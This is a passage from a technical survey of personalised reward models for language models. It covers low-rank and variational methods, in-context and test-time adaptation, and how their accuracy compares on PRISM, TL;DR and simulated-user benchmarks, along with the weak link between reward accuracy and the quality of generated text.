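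For a fixed number of comparisons, the formula favours one comparison per rater. This makes sense for measuring how good a model is, but not for learning personal weights, because one choice from each person gives almost no information about which tastes tend to occur in the same person. To learn a basis, developers need several comparisons from each of many people.

### Weights that are uncertain

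PReF and LoRe give each user a single best estimate of their weights, whether it comes from five comparisons or 500. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) instead represents each user and each basis reward by a normal distribution in a shared space. A network computes the user's distribution from their past comparisons, so a new user needs no fitting. A basis reward gets more weight the closer its distribution is to the user's, and this distance depends on both the means and the standard deviations. The weights are positive and sum to one.

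Training then makes less confident predictions when the basis rewards with substantial weight disagree. If μ and v are the weighted mean and variance of the basis rewards' gaps, the probability of the observed choice is

σ(μ / √(1 + πv/8)).

For example, suppose two basis rewards have equal weight, and their gaps for a pair of responses are 2 and −1. The mean gap is 0.5, and the variance of 2.25 lowers the predicted chance from 62% to 59%. If all the weight is on one basis reward, the variance is zero, so it does not adjust the prediction.

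This variance differs slightly from the uncertainty that motivates the method. A user whose thousands of comparisons show that they like both styles equally gets the same reduction as a new user whose weights are equal for lack of evidence. The spread of the user's own distribution is flawed in a different way, because it shrinks with every extra comparison even if the user's choices contradict one another.

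A simpler way to handle scarce data is to shrink each user's weights towards a shared baseline, as a ridge penalty can do in the full bilinear model. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this for image generation in *Personalize at Test Time*. They write each user's weights as G + bᵢ, where G is shared by all users and bᵢ is a personal deviation, and penalise only the deviation. They alternate between fitting the weights and improving the network that scores the images.

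Suppose the population's weight on detail is 0.8, and a new user has made only one choice, picking the less detailed of two answers that differ by one unit of detail. With the same penalty strength as in the earlier example, shrinking the user's weight towards zero gives −0.40, so after one choice the model predicts that the user dislikes detail. Shrinking it towards 0.8 gives 0.24, so the model still predicts a preference for detail.

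### Moving the low rank into the network

All these methods give users different mixtures of the same scores (or, in PAL-A, different ideal points in the same space). *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) formally states the assumption for the linear case, which is that every user's true reward is exactly a weighted sum of features from one shared, possibly non-linear, representation. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and adapts the network that computes the reward to each user.

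They build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a network's original weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices. For user i, the addition is BWᵢ. Everybody shares B, which determines the directions in which the network can change, while Wᵢ is personal. Placing all the users' additions side by side gives

[BW₁, BW₂, …, BW_N] = B[W₁, W₂, …, W_N],

a matrix whose rank is at most the number of columns in B. Giving each user a separate B would keep each addition low-rank but would share nothing between users.

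This is more flexible than reweighting fixed scores, since one user's network can detect a quality that another's doesn't, but it needs many more personal parameters. For a single 4,096 × 4,096 layer and rank 8, each Wᵢ has 32,768 entries. Storing them for a million users takes 131 GB in single precision, compared with 20 MB for five weights each. The reward is also no longer linear in the personal parameters, so adapting to a new user isn't a logistic regression. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting policies are close to optimal, apart from a bias that depends on how diverse the users' preferences are.

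### How different the users need to be

If no user's choices depend on humour, a model can't learn from the data what makes an answer funny. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* tries to determine exactly when such gaps matter. It considers a system that repeatedly answers users, observes which response they choose, and refits both the shared representation and the user weights. Regret here is the total reward lost by not giving each user their best response.

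The theorem's diversity condition is that users' weights span every direction of the shared representation in which an error could change somebody's best response. If the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. If it fails, then by the theorem regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, for a broad class of learning methods. A simple way to meet the condition is to have users whose weights span all r dimensions, which takes at least r users.

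The theorem assumes that there are finitely many users, that the possible models form a closed and bounded set, and that each user's best response to nearly every prompt beats all others by at least some fixed amount. This last assumption makes bounded regret possible, because small errors in the reward can't change the best response. This is a strong assumption for a language model, which can usually write two almost equally good answers. The paper defends it by treating imperceptible differences in quality as ties.

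The claim that diversity is necessary has a problem, because the theorem's other assumptions already guarantee that the diversity condition holds, so the logarithmic lower bound never applies. If the condition failed, some models with the wrong representation would give every user almost exactly the right rewards. But with a fixed gap between the best response and the rest, those models would also choose the right response for every user and so cause no regret. The paper's result for a fixed dataset is consistent with this, since it relies on the same assumptions without mentioning diversity. The simulations don't test whether diversity is necessary, because they only use a case in which the condition holds.

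Diversity among the training users matters more clearly for people who join later, whom a theorem about a fixed set of users doesn't cover. Suppose the training users care only about detail and brevity. The basis can then fit all of them perfectly without having a score for humour. If a newcomer cares mostly about humour, no mixture of the existing scores will describe their preferences, however many questions they answer.

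### Observed context or learned weights

Observed context makes it possible to personalise a user's first answer, whereas a model given only user identities has to treat all new users alike. Chen and colleagues suggest starting new users with the average of the users seen so far. But learned weights can distinguish two people with the same age, education and job, and they don't depend on the developer having recorded the right facts about them.

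The two can work together. Let the context predict a starting point and let the user's choices correct it:

wᵢ = Uᵀxᵢ + bᵢ,

with a penalty on bᵢ. This is the mixed logit idea applied to a few basis rewards instead of thousands of embedding entries. With 50 user features and rank 5, U has only 250 entries.

In the earlier rank-2 example, a scientist had a weight of 1.7 on detail and 0.5 on brevity, and a 73% chance of preferring the long technical answer to the short plain one. Suppose one scientist chooses the plain answer in five similar comparisons. With the same penalty as before, their weights move to about 0.44 and 1.60, and their chance of choosing the technical answer drops to 32%. A scientist who hasn't answered any questions still gets the original 73% prediction.

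Barreto and colleagues mention existing methods that combine demographic data with ranked pairs. The context adds more the better it predicts the user's weights. If it predicts them poorly, Uᵀxᵢ is hardly better than the population average, and most of the personalisation has to come from the user's own choices.

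## Reward models that read a user's past choices

A network that takes a user's earlier comparisons as input can replace the small regression that fits weights to each new user. The reward becomes R(H, s, a), where H is a list of the user's past prompts, each with the response they chose and the one they rejected. H replaces the user context x, and the network's parameters, which all users share, replace Θ. Some methods also accept a written description of the user.

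To train such a network, developers give it some of a person's comparisons as H and have it predict another choice by the same person. They repeat this over many people so that the network learns how past choices predict new ones.

### One step instead of a regression

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse the simplest network of this kind, a single layer of linear attention. It turns out to be a bilinear model. For each past comparison, take the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let m be the average of these differences. The predicted chance that the user prefers a₁ to a₀ is then

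σ(mᵀUd),

where d is the difference between the new embeddings, as before. The average m acts as the user context and U as the interaction matrix, so developers only need to record people's choices. But U is much larger than Θ. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers it has 16.8 million entries, compared with 204,800 for 50 user features. Fitting U is still a convex problem. The theorem that guarantees a unique solution requires users' average choices to vary in every direction, which takes at least 4,096 kinds of user.

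Apart from a factor of ½, m is the gradient of the user's average log-likelihood when all weights are zero. The network replaces a full logistic regression with one gradient step, rescaled by U, but one U can't give the correct weights for every user. Suppose responses differ by one unit of a single feature. For a user whose true weight is 1, m approaches 0.46, so U = 2.16 gives the correct weight. For a user whose true weight is 4, m approaches 0.96, and the same U gives a weight of 2.09. The model then predicts that this user picks the higher-scoring response 89% of the time, but the true figure is 98%.

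Sun and colleagues prove that, with a fixed linear step, an error of this kind can remain even with unlimited comparisons. The proof does not support their broader conclusion that adapting to unseen users from binary choices alone is impossible, because an ordinary logistic regression on the same choices would recover the weight of 4, given enough of them. Larger networks can still have a similar problem in practice. In a simulation, a GPT-2 model correctly predicted 92.5% of choices for users like those in training but 69.4% for users from a different population.

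Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose. In a standard model of decision-making, people choose faster when they have a stronger preference, and the reward gap between two options is proportional to the average choice (coded as +1 or −1) divided by the average response time. With response times, GPT-2's accuracy on the unfamiliar population rose to 87.5%. In an experiment where 42 people chose between pairs of foods, accuracy on held-out people rose from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 past choices each.

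The method is harder to use for personalisation than these figures suggest. The theory averages choices and response times over many people who share the same reward, but a single user normally answers each question only once. Response times for long answers would also depend on their length and the user's reading speed.

### When the network ignores the user

Variational Preference Learning (VPL) passes the user's past choices through a larger network. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses an encoder to turn a few comparisons into a latent vector z, whose entries have no preset meaning. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each entry, and the system samples z from that distribution. A second network, the decoder, computes the reward from z and the embedding of a new response. The decoder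 has to be non-linear, because a linear one would add the same z term to both responses' rewards, and the term would cancel when they were compared.

Training maximises

log-likelihood of the choices − β × (distance of z's distribution from a standard normal).

The penalty keeps the encoder from memorising individual users. But the encoder can reduce the penalty to zero by returning a standard normal distribution for everyone. In that case, called posterior collapse, z is only noise, the decoder learns to ignore it, and the model applies the same reward function to every user.

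Poddar and colleagues found clear clusters of users in z, so collapse doesn't always happen. But *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports repeated collapse on UF-P-4, a dataset with four types of simulated user, who care about helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. In tests with two sizes of Llama model and three values of β, no entry of z had a mean that varied noticeably between users. Accuracy with the smaller model was 57.0%, compared with 57.1% for a single reward for all users.

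Kim and Kim attribute the collapse of z to the difficulty of compressing varied text into one vector, and to a decoder that can already predict many choices from the prompt and response. The penalty itself seems a less likely cause, because on a simpler dataset with two user types, z collapsed at the smallest penalty weight β they tried but not at the larger ones. Even an active z may help little. In one setting on that dataset, 88% of its entries were active, but accuracy was 62.37%, compared with 62.25% for a single reward.

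The fix pairs each user with an imaginary one who made the opposite choice in every comparison. A penalty trains the encoder to give the two users opposite means and the same variance, which requires using the labels that mark which response won. Together with a more flexible distribution for z and a decoder that z can influence more strongly, this made 82% of z's entries active on UF-P-4 and raised accuracy to 61.6%. Flipping a quarter of the labels hardly changed the result, but accuracy fell to 58.1% with only two to four comparisons per user.

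Poddar and colleagues also report that different values of z can produce rewards of very different sizes, which makes it hard to train one policy for all users. They replace the reward with the response's average predicted probability of being preferred to other responses in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1. This is a Borda count for one user, so it keeps that user's ranking.

### Writing the choices into the model

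A language model can also take the past comparisons as text in its prompt, with no separate encoder. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether such models use the labels. They swapped enough of the "chosen" and "rejected" labels to reverse the correct prediction for a new pair. When the models had initially predicted correctly, they changed their prediction only 14% of the time.

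The models made some use of the examples. On one dataset, adding them raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new pairs was only 53%. It had probably learned to recognise particular prompts and responses instead of the users' tastes. Telling the model to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help.

Their alternative, preference-aligned test-time training, changes some of the model's weights for each user. These weights are in a few of the network's layers. Let k⁺ and k⁻ be a layer's internal activations at the end of a chosen and a rejected response. For each comparison, the method adds

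ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

to the layer's weight matrix, where η is a step size and v is a vector computed from the weights that produce the final score. A new response then tends to get a higher reward if its activations resemble those of responses the user chose. The update has a simple formula, so the system doesn't need to send gradients back through the network for each user. Since v is the same for everyone, storing a user's version of a layer takes one vector instead of a whole matrix.

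Wang, Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, reversing every label in a user's history reverses the sign of the history's effect on the reward gap between two responses, but not its size. The prediction may still stay the same. For example, if the shared model favours a response by 1 and the user's history adds 0.5, reversing the labels lowers the gap from 1.5 to 0.5, so the same response wins. In the label-reversal test, reversing the labels changed this method's prediction 78% of the time.

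The update uses the same step size for every comparison, regardless of the probability the model assigned to the user's choice. If four comparisons should all move the weights equally in one direction, a single misclick halves the total change. The changes also add up, so 40 similar comparisons would move the weights ten times as far as four. The experiments always use four, and a developer with longer histories would probably need to average the updates or reduce η.

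### Learning a good starting point

Another way to avoid overfitting is to start close to a good solution and adapt only a little. *One Adapts to Any* uses Meta Reward Modeling, which models each user's reward as a weighted sum of two basis rewards. All users start with the same weights, and one gradient step on a user's comparisons personalises them. During training, the method takes this step using a tenth of a user's comparisons and tests the result on the rest. It then adjusts both the starting weights and the basis rewards so that the step works better.

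A single step can't make the weights grow without limit, as a regression without a penalty can. On the PRISM conversations, accuracy for new users fell from 64.9% to 63.1% when each user's weights were trained separately instead.

However, the step may be too small to personalise much. On PRISM, the method uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, so the first step changes each weight by only about 0.001, whatever the size of the gradient. Unless the basis rewards differ greatly, a change that small can only alter predictions between responses that are nearly tied. The paper also finds that two basis rewards are only slightly better than one. With one, the personal weight only sets how reliably the user is predicted to choose the response with the higher shared reward. Most of the method's accuracy therefore probably comes from a good shared reward.

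Training also gives extra weight to users whose choices the model predicts badly, whether they have unusual tastes or choose carelessly. In the same test, this raised accuracy from 37.2% to 37.9% for the tenth of new users whose choices the model predicted least accurately.

### Putting preferences into words

P-GenRM (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a language model that writes out its evaluation. It takes three of the user's past choices, any preferences the user has stated, and the new prompt with its candidate responses. It first describes the user, then lists weighted criteria, and finally scores the responses.

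The weights can change with the prompt. The bilinear model allows this only if the embedding separates the topics. In one published example, a user's weight on creativity is 10 out of 100 for music recommendations. For a question about moral responsibility, the same user's list doesn't include creativity, and openness to philosophical discussion gets 15.

A description of a user's preferences can sound right but miss what decided their choices. Training rewards P-GenRM both for covering the user's stated preferences and for predicting their choice. When Zhang and colleagues removed the second reward, accuracy on a set of Chatbot Arena conversations fell from 71.1% to 69.1%. Using more past choices also raised accuracy, from 59.8% with one to 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, but a fourth didn't help.

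P-GenRM can make up for a user's short history by using the preferences of similar users. It converts the written descriptions into vectors, groups them around 50 typical users called prototypes, and finds the new user's closest matches within their group. It then scores the responses again using those matches' preferences and adds their average score to the user's own.

| Evaluations averaged | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
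|---|---|---|
| 1 for the user | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 8 for similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| 16 for the user | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 16 for the user, 8 for similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 for the user, 16 for similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 32 for the user | 75.6% | 67.7% |

Data from similar users is a poor substitute for the user's own choices. Adding data from eight similar users to 16 of the user's own evaluations helps, but 32 of the user's evaluations alone work almost as well, and the difference is well within the standard errors. The benefit disappears with 16 similar users. Their average has the same total weight as the average of eight, so the additional users were presumably a worse match.

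### The cost of each user and each response

All five methods have to run a language model on the new response, as the bilinear model does. The table shows the additional work.

| Method | For each new user | For each response |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in-context adaptation | Average the choices and multiply by U once | 4,096 multiplications |
| VPL | Two to eight survey answers and one pass through the encoder | One pass through a small network |
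| Test-time training | One pass through the language model for four comparisons | Apply the changed weights at the last token |
| Meta Reward Modeling | One gradient step, then store two weights | Two basis rewards |
| P-GenRM | Three past choices | A written evaluation, or up to 32 of them |

With models of about half a billion and one billion parameters, test-time training took 2.4 to 4.7 seconds to adapt to and score a batch of 32 samples. It was about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the comparisons in the prompt, and 6 to 10 times as fast as three steps of ordinary fine-tuning for each sample.

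P-GenRM needs the most compute because it generates its evaluation one token at a time and produces a new one for each prompt. On eight A100 GPUs, its eight-billion-parameter version took 14 minutes to process the Chatbot Arena test set. Averaging 24 evaluations took only 23 minutes because they can run in parallel. These times may be acceptable for testing a model, but reinforcement learning requires scoring far more responses.

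VPL's main cost is in training. Kim and Kim measured 23.8 GPU-hours with an eight-billion-parameter model, and their fix added less than 1%.

### What replaces the bilinear model's guarantees

A neural network can learn non-linear effects without hand-designed features. P-GenRM can also take a request such as "keep it respectful and factual" as text.

In exchange, developers usually give up convex fitting, so two training runs can produce different models, and one of them may ignore the user. Linear in-context adaptation keeps both convex fitting and a weight vector for each user, Uᵀm. With VPL or test-time training, a developer has to score many responses to find out what a user's reward favours. P-GenRM's criteria are easy to read, but they may not have determined the score, even if they look plausible.

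The error bounds are harder to replace. Pessimism would need a substitute for the matrix Σ. The spread of VPL's z is one possibility, but VPL's training can collapse, in which case the encoder assigns the same uncertainty to every user.

Serving an anonymous audience also takes more computation. The bilinear model needs only the audience's average context, but with a non-linear network, developers have to score each response for a large sample of users and average the results.

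## How well personalised reward models predict real people's choices

On PRISM, where people judged answers to their own prompts, the best personalised reward models beat a single shared reward by less than two percentage points, and in one comparison none beat it. With simulated users, the gain can exceed 25 points. Much of the gap between these results probably comes from how researchers obtained the preferences.

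### Who made the choices

| Dataset | Who chose | Data per person |
|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2, UF-P-4, PersonalLLM | Simulated users, who follow a rule that researchers set | As much as the researchers want |
| Reddit TL;DR | Annotators comparing two summaries of someone else's Reddit post, known only by an ID | About 3,750 pairs from each of 40 annotators |
| PRISM | People choosing between answers in their own conversations with language models | About six dialogues from each of 1,287 people |

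The figures for real people come from *One Adapts to Any*, which excluded anyone with very little data. It trained on half the people and treated the other half as new users. It also split each person's data equally between fitting and testing, which left only about three dialogues to learn from for each new PRISM user. To imitate scarce feedback on TL;DR as well, it used only 100 or 150 pairs from each training annotator and 50 from each new one.

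The TL;DR dataset has plenty of choices per person, but its 40 annotators can't show the full range of people's tastes, and they all did the same narrow task. Their choices may also reflect how each annotator interpreted the instructions. PRISM covers far more people, but it mixes differences in taste with differences in topic.

### Accuracy on real choices

Three papers tested several methods on the same split of the data. *One Adapts to Any* uses embeddings from an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Lee, Kweon and colleagues, who proposed variational reward factorization (VRF), fine-tune the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses Qwen2.5-0.5B.

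The table includes two methods not yet described. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) is a transformer that predicts a user's choice from embeddings of their earlier comparisons. SynthesizeMe writes a description of the user from their past choices and gives it to a language model acting as judge.

The table shows the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly. Only figures in the same column are comparable, and dashes mark missing figures.

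| Method | PRISM, Skywork 8B | PRISM, Qwen3 0.6B | PRISM, Qwen2.5 0.5B | TL;DR, Skywork 8B | TL;DR, Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 64.2 | 60.2 | 64.5 | 68.2 | 60.4 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 58.8 | 60.3 | 67.9 | 56.7 |
| PAL | 61.4 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 60.6 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 68.8 | 61.0 |
| PReF | – | – | 62.7 | – | – |
| GPO | 64.2 | – | – | 68.6 | – |
| SynthesizeMe | 64.5 | – | – | 68.0 | – |
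| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9 | – | – | 69.5 | – |
| VRF | – | 61.6 | – | – | 62.4 |

On PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling scored 0.7 points above the single reward and VRF scored 1.4 above it. In the Qwen2.5 column, the single reward scored highest, 1.8 points above PReF. The gains on TL;DR were slightly larger, at 1.3 and 2.0 points. VPL scored below the single reward in every column. LoRe scored below it on PRISM but 0.6 points above it in both TL;DR columns. This is consistent with TL;DR having more data per person, but results varied by about a point between random splits.

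*One Adapts to Any* also reports 65.2% for Meta Reward Modeling on PRISM, but with newer Skywork embeddings than the single shared reward uses. In this comparison, training on other participants' choices improved accuracy more than personalisation did. The original Skywork model predicted 59.5% of new users' choices on PRISM. Fitting a single shared reward to other participants' choices raised this to 64.2%, and personalising it added another 0.7 percentage points.

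The two methods that beat the single reward most clearly did so in the papers that proposed them. This could happen even with sound tests, because researchers seldom publish a method that loses, but they also usually know how to tune their own method better than other people's. Rezk and colleagues had no reward model of their own, and they attribute the weak results partly to published code that didn't reproduce the published figures. They also had to change PReF's design so that it could score a single response.

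Their main figure for the single reward on PRISM is 77.9%, much higher than the 64.5% in the table. To save computation, they tested that version on only one pair from each of 139 new users, so the figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The full test set gives better evidence, and the single reward came first there too.

On TL;DR, Rezk and colleagues found large gains for LoRe, which predicted 82.6% of choices, and PAL, which predicted 87.0%. The single reward predicted 73.7%, while VPL and PReF fell below 70%. The ten training annotators supplied about 2,100 comparisons each and the 31 new ones had 100 each, far more than in the other two papers. The extra data may not explain the whole difference, because Rezk and colleagues describe these preferences as simple and binary, and such preferences are easy to detect from a few choices.

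### What a low accuracy can mean

An accuracy of 65% may be close to the best possible. If a person's rewards for the two responses differ by 0.6 on every pair, the Bradley–Terry model implies that they choose the higher-scoring response 65% of the time, so even a perfect model of that person would be no more accurate than that. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a small gain from personalisation means that people mostly agree, that they choose inconsistently, or that three dialogues are too few to reveal their tastes.

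Lee, Kweon and colleagues score the predicted probabilities by their average negative log-likelihood. Lower is better, and a model that predicts 50% for every pair scores 0.693. On PRISM, the single reward scored 0.686, barely better than that, although it predicted 60% of choices correctly. VRF scored 0.635. On TL;DR with 150 training pairs per annotator, both were worse than always predicting 50%, with the single reward at 0.728 and VRF at 0.720.

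A model can predict most choices correctly and still have a poor likelihood if it is too confident when it is wrong. On PRISM, the average difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 8.4 points with the single shared reward to 2.7 with VRF. Better calibration is useful for methods that depend on the size of the reward gap. However, VRF is designed to make less extreme predictions, and dividing every shared reward by a well-chosen constant would have the same effect without any information about the user. Some of the improvement may therefore not come from personalisation.

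### Larger gains on simulated users

The largest gain is on UF-P-2. With a small Qwen model, Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that a single reward for all users predicted 49.9% of choices, VPL 50.2%, Meta Reward Modeling 69.6%, and their own test-time training 75.4%. Since the single reward did no better than chance, it captured nothing that the users agree on, and nearly everything that can be learned about their choices is specific to each user. Real users agree much more, since most prefer a correct answer to a garbled one.

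How much personalisation helps depends on how much users disagree. Lee, Kweon and colleagues varied the level of disagreement using PersonalLLM, where each simulated user's preferences come from a weighted mix of ten reward models.

| Simulated users | Single reward | VRF | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very diverse | 90.4% | 95.3% | 4.9 points |
| Moderately diverse | 91.1% | 95.1% | 4.0 points |
| Nearly uniform | 94.7% | 96.6% | 1.9 points |

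The very diverse users in PersonalLLM each follow one of the ten reward models almost exclusively, yet they agree enough for a single reward to predict 90% of their choices. In the test by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, a single reward predicted only 48.8% of choices on PersonalLLM. Results from the same benchmark can therefore be impossible to compare unless researchers also use the same users and response pairs.

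PReF's results can depend heavily on the set-up. In the very diverse case, it predicted 94.4% of choices by users in its training data but only 81.1% of choices by new users, well below the single reward's 90.5%. Shenfeld and colleagues had reported better results for new users in a test with 84 simulated users, each with two traits such as a liking for short answers. After a new user had given 20 answers, responses chosen with PReF beat the original model's 85% of the time, compared with 80% for VPL and 61% for PAL. A language model simulated the users and judged the responses.

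PReF's results on PRISM also come from choices that language models simulated. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, with fewer than ten answers per user, PReF improved on a single reward by 10 to 15% on AUC-ROC, which measures how well a model separates preferred responses from rejected ones. This is a much bigger improvement than any in the table above from participants' real choices, although AUC-ROC and accuracy are different measures.

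### PReF's test with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer picked the better of two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF learned the volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. In the last 15, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's default response and a version of it adapted to those weights. The volunteers didn't know that the two halves had different purposes. They preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

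This is the most direct evidence here that a personal reward can produce answers that people like. The base rewards were learned entirely from users simulated by a language model, yet they carried over to real people well enough to be useful. It is also practical to ask a new user to make fifteen choices.

The study can't show how much of the 67% came from personalisation. If the base rewards favour something that nearly everybody likes, such as a clearer layout, volunteers would prefer the adapted answers even with the wrong person's weights. The researchers could have checked this by showing some volunteers answers adapted to somebody else.

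The interval is also wider than the roughly 62% to 72% expected if all 420 choices were independent. If the researchers calculated it from the 28 volunteers' individual win rates, those rates had a standard deviation of about 26 points. Chance alone would produce about 12 points with 15 choices each. In that case, the benefit varied a great deal from person to person, and some volunteers probably preferred the default answers.

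### Replacing one user's weights with another's

In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) made this check in a different setting. A language model received a summary of a user's past reviews and wrote 64 explanations of why a product or place would suit that user. Each method then picked one explanation, and the researchers measured its word overlap with what the user had written.

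VPL, PAL, PReF, LoRe and GPO learned about each user from labelled pairs drawn from up to eight of that user's past reviews. The researchers' own ranker used no labelled pairs. It is a small network that takes as input the language model's internal vectors for the task, the user summary and the candidate text. The researchers trained it on other examples to predict the overlap score, ROUGE-L, directly. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which run from 0 to 1.

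| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker without preference labels | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| GPO | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |

The ranker matched VPL, did at least as well as the three methods that give users weights on shared rewards or prototypes, and did slightly worse than GPO. When the researchers gave each user another user's fitted weights or past examples, no trained method's score changed by more than 0.0008. The personal part of these models therefore had almost no effect on the quality of the chosen text, so the differences in the table must come from what each method learned about users in general.

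Ma, Zhang and Zhao say this happened because the language model had already seen the user summary, so all 64 candidates were personalised before any reward model scored them. That seems plausible, and it would apply to many real products. Eight past reviews may also have been too few. No person compared the explanations. The researchers labelled whichever candidate had more word overlap as preferred, so the result is evidence about predicting people's writing rather than their choices.

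### A benchmark of personal criteria

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, try to isolate personal preference by keeping general quality the same. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user, along with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet those criteria and another to avoid them. Human annotators scored the first kind at about 4.9 out of 5 on the personal criteria and the second at about 1.5.

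Gemini 3 Flash, the best reward model tested, chose correctly 72 to 76% of the time, depending on the subject area. The models saw nothing about the user, though Ma, Gao and colleagues take this result as a sign that current models struggle with personalisation. Any score above 50% therefore came from the question and the two answers alone, so many of the personal criteria must be things most people asking the question would want. The annotators also rated the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on helpfulness, so the pairs differed in more than personal fit.

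Methods designed for personalisation did worse than an ordinary reward model. After training on another dataset, VPL scored 58 to 67% and PAL about 50%, while a Skywork model of similar size scored 67 to 72%. The benchmark has only one question per user, so there are no past choices to learn from, and it isn't a fair test of how well these methods adapt to a user.

### Does recorded context predict preferences?

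None of these comparisons gives the reward model a person's age, country or education, the sort of context the bilinear reward xᵀΘφ was designed to use. VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF all learn from people's choices instead. It is therefore still unclear how much demographic facts explain people's choices between responses, and the related evidence is mixed.

In the film experiment with Personalized GRPO, grouping people by demographics helped but grouping them at random didn't, which suggests that demographics carry some information about which films people watch. User features also helped Yahoo's news recommender, but most of those features recorded past behaviour.

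People's own descriptions of what they want may be less informative than their choices. PRISM's participants wrote instructions for how a model should behave towards them. Shenfeld and colleagues found that answers following these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, while PReF's answers did so 76.7% of the time after five choices. But language models simulated the choices and judged the answers, so the participants themselves might have disagreed.

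Raw records of a user's history can make predictions worse. In *Personalized RewardBench*, adding a user's ten most relevant past questions to the input lowered the reward models' accuracy. When Ma, Gao and colleagues first trained another model to turn those questions into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. The history evidently contained useful information that an ordinary reward model couldn't extract. The bilinear model avoids part of this problem because it learns how to use x from the comparisons, but x still has to contain relevant information.

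### What weak predictors would mean for the bilinear model

Suppose that a shared baseline and personal taste each account for half of the variation in reward gaps, and that both are normally distributed. The baseline alone then identifies the response a person really likes better 75% of the time. If x explains a tenth of the variation in personal taste, adding x to the baseline raises this figure to only 76.6%. If x explained half, the figure would rise to 83%. Random errors in people's choices would make both gains smaller.

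A gain of this size is easily lost in estimation error. Suppose 50 user features together explain 5% of the variation in how much weight people give to technical detail, and we know this weight exactly for everyone in the training data. With fewer than about 1,000 people in that data, an ordinary least-squares fit would predict a new person's weight less accurately than the population average does. The PRISM split in *One Adapts to Any* has about 640 people for training. A penalty that shrinks the personal rows of Θ towards zero would prevent most of this loss of accuracy, but the model would then behave almost like a single reward shared by everyone.

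Small groups of annotators can also make demographics look informative when they aren't. With 40 people, ten features unrelated to taste will explain, on average, about 26% of the variation in any one weight by chance. TL;DR therefore has far too few annotators to test demographic predictors, even with 150,000 comparisons.

Context that poorly predicts individuals' preferences can still help a developer choose one response for a whole audience. If people fall into two equally large groups, and group membership explains 5% of the variation in a taste, the groups' averages differ by about 0.45 standard deviations. A developer who knows only that an audience consists mainly of one group could reasonably change the response to suit that group, even though many of its members would have preferred the original.

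### Why better predictions need not give better responses

A reward model's accuracy counts every pair of responses equally, but best-of-N sampling uses only the top-ranked response. Ten responses, for example, form 45 pairs. A reward model that ranks the worst response first and the other nine in the correct order gets 36 pairs right, or 80%, yet best-of-N sampling always returns the worst response. If it instead ranks the best response first and the other nine in reverse order, it gets only 20% of pairs right, but sampling always returns the best response.

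The problem also occurs in real reward models, though in a less extreme form. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting language model's performance, and reward models with similar accuracy produced language models that performed quite differently.

Rezk and colleagues looked for the same problem in personalised reward models that steer a language model while it writes. The score used for steering adds the reward to the language model's log-probability. They first checked whether this score still ranked people's chosen responses above the rejected ones. The reward model's accuracy predicted this poorly. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was between 0.08 and 0.31 on TL;DR and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM.

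They then tested the generated text itself with a new benchmark, Pref-LaMP, in which a model writes a title for a research paper from its abstract. They compared each title with the one the paper's author chose, using ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap. The table gives results for a seven-billion-parameter language model.

| Method | Reward model's accuracy | Overlap with the author's title |
|---|---|---|
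| No reward model | – | 45.5 |
| Single reward | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe with a different training schedule | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Eight relevant examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

LoRe and the single reward produced equally good titles despite a difference of almost 20 points in accuracy. Of the two versions of LoRe, the more accurate one produced worse titles on average, though its results varied widely between training runs. Putting relevant examples of the author's preferences in the prompt worked best and needed no reward model, but this advantage depended on the size of the language model. With half a billion parameters, using examples scored 40.0, below both LoRe's 41.4 and the unaided model's 40.3.

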